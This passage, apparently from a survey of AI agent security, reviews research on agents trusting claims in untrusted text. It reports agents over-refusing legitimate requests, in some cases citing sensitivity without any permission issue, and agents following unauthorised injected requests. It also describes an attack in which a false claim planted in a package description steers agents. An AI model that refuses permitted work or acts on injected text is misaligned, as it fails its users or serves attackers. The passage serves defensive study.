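Without that fact, the two versions are identical to the model, as in the theorem. Ten models from early 2026 carried out 59.9 per cent of the unauthorised requests and failed to carry out 39.1 per cent of the authorised ones. These error rates add up to 99 per cent, close to the 100 per cent that the theorem requires. When the program supplied the author of each text and the user's permissions, the models carried out far fewer of the unauthorised requests, 14.5 per cent, but still failed to carry out 37.1 per cent of the authorised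 ones.

A program outside the model that blocks every unauthorised call prevents the first kind of error but not the second, because it cannot make an authorised call that the model never attempts. Even with such a block, the models handled both versions correctly in only 63 per cent of pairs. Siu and colleagues examined failures on authorised requests and found that in 22 per cent of them the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning permission. Some other failures came from the test's five-turn limit.

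An agent often has to look up the deciding fact itself. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this on simulated company systems whose records were all trustworthy. Looking something up can itself break a rule. For example, an agent may have to confirm that someone has verified a supplier before it opens the supplier's confidential bank details. An agent that opens the verification record and the bank details at the same time has broken the rule, even if it then refuses to pay.

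On 100 tasks, some of them kept because models found them hard, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both versions correctly 59.8 per cent of the time. It seldom opened records too early but refused or put off 31.8 per cent of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59.3 per cent but made the opposite mistake. It read protected records too early in 34.3 per cent of the unauthorised cases, though it never took a forbidden action. Across all 11 models, 78.3 per cent of violations were premature reads, and only 9.3 per cent were wrong decisions by a model that already had the evidence it needed.

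In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, four models had success rates of 30.6 to 86.1 per cent without help. When Zhao and Lin told them which checks to make, but not the results, every model scored at least 97 per cent. The models could apply the rules but had not worked out in advance which ones mattered. A company that knows its own procedures could list the checks for its agent, but Ines could hardly do that for every email she receives.

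### Asking the user

The simplest way for an agent to check a claim about what Ines approved is to ask her. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found requests for approval in 15 commercial systems, making such requests one of the most common protections in industry. They are useful only if people can tell good requests from bad ones.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24.2 per cent when they saw the most informative of four designs. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and it was unclear whether arranging those facts better also helped.

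At these rates, people shown the conventional prompt were 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one, so an approval multiplies the odds that a request is legitimate by 1.7. With the best design, it multiplies them by 3.5. An agent weighing a benefit of 10 against a harm of 1,000 needs odds of 100 to 1 that the request is legitimate before it goes ahead. For an approval to justify going ahead, the agent would therefore have to be 98.4 per cent sure before asking with the conventional prompt, or 96.6 per cent sure with the best design. Ines would probably be better at judging whether she had approved a dinner than the people in the experiment were at judging steps in a workflow, but her approval would still be weak evidence if she clicked in a hurry.

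People also tire of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had not explained what the action would do. Protection need not require constant interruption. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But an approval protects only against the effects that the prompt describes.

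### Learning from mostly false data

Because checking claims takes a lot of work, it matters how much an agent can learn from a few verified facts and a large amount of unreliable text. Statisticians have studied a version of this problem, and their results show how a small amount of trusted information can help, though they are only an analogy for language agents.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers data in which only a fraction α of the points comes from the source of interest. The rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the honest ones. If α is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer, because the false data may look like honest data from a different source. But a method may still be able to do list-decodable learning, which means returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is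 close to the truth.

To see why the list can be short, suppose the assistant has 100 reports of how far a hotel is from the venue and knows that at least 20 are honest. If the honest reports agree, the true distance appears at least 20 times. At most five distances can appear that often, so the assistant can narrow the answer to five candidates even if 80 reports are lies. Real measurements vary, which makes the mathematics harder, but the principle is similar. False data close to the honest data can shift an estimate only slightly, and false data far enough away to shift it a lot forms a separate group.

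In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few points that it knows to be honest. Charikar and colleagues note that about log m of them should be enough to choose among m candidates. If each verified point has an even chance of exposing any given wrong candidate, nine points leave less than a 1 per cent chance that any wrong one survives among five candidates, and 17 points are enough for 1,000. So if an attacker multiplies the false data 200-fold, the learner needs only eight more verified points.

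Greater precision costs more. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied the average of normally distributed data. To guarantee that one answer on the list lies within ε of the true average, the list needs a length L of about

exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

up to a constant in the exponent. Halving ε multiplies the logarithm of L by four. The number of trusted points in their method grows with log L/ε², so it is still far smaller than the list.

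The analogy fails for Ines's assistant in several ways. The theorems assume that honest data points are independent samples from one source, but the emails in an inbox concern different matters. A true claim may also appear only once, like the warning about the payment page, and a method that looked for groups would discard it. The verified facts have to bear on the same question as the unverified claims, so confirming Maria's address doesn't help the assistant judge claims about the dinner. Finally, the learner has to know a minimum value for α, and an attacker who can write any amount of text can push α below that minimum.

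### Signed messages

The second analogy comes from computer systems that have to keep working when some of their parts fail. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

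If messages are unsigned, loyal generals can be sure of acting together and obeying a loyal commander only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. The proof for three generals compares two situations. In the first, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. In the second, the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both situations, so he must attack in both because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat in the second situation, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

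The Byzantine generals problem can be solved for any number of traitors if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. A lying lieutenant then cannot fake a loyal commander's order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they exchange them, and both can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as to retreat. Similarly, a single message with Ines's genuine signature would outweigh any number of emails about what she supposedly said.

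But signatures solve a narrower problem than the one an agent faces, because the generals only need to agree on what the commander ordered. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods cannot make a faulty input correct, and a dishonest seller can easily sign a false statement. Most strangers who write to Ines also have no key that her assistant knows. Even a known signer may lack the authority to ask for a particular action. Fernández-Fernández (2026) notes in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that, for agents in general, proof of identity may be necessary for authorisation but is never enough.

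Language models may take a signature as evidence that a statement is true, a problem the generals did not have. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse package falsely claimed in its description that development of the other had stopped. The agent chose the worse package in all 72 tests. When the publisher's entry carried a valid signature, the agent chose that package 69 times, and in half of its answers it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as the publisher's own statement did not change the results.

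### Who may make a claim

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has standing to make a claim, which is easier than checking whether the claim is true. A claim is admissible if the speaker is its subject or if the platform has authorised the speaker to make claims of that kind, such as claims about maintenance. A publisher may therefore describe its own package but may not, without such authorisation, announce that a competitor's has stopped development. A program can decide this from the platform's records of who published what, without finding out whether development has stopped.

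*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to permissions by trusting a source only for particular decisions. An agent may rely on a company directory for a permitted recipient's address, but a document it retrieves may not add a new recipient. In Ines's case, the organiser could supply the date of the dinner, but only Ines could give her approval. The assistant would not have to judge whether the organiser is honest about her approval, because nothing the organiser says could count as approval. This kind of trust is narrower than endorsement, which covers every later use of the data.

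Checking standing had few side effects in the tests. It flagged 0.9 per cent of 645 pairs of ordinary package and product descriptions. Louck and colleagues removed the offending sentence from flagged entries and let the agent choose again, which stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check relies on a language model to work out what each sentence is about, so an attacker can try to confuse the model. An attacker who knew about the check still changed 1.7 per cent of decisions.

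Some models need such a check more than others. When agents had to install a package rather than just name one, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 59.7 per cent of cases. A rule about standing would not have protected Ines from the bad suitcase, because the seller was praising its own product.
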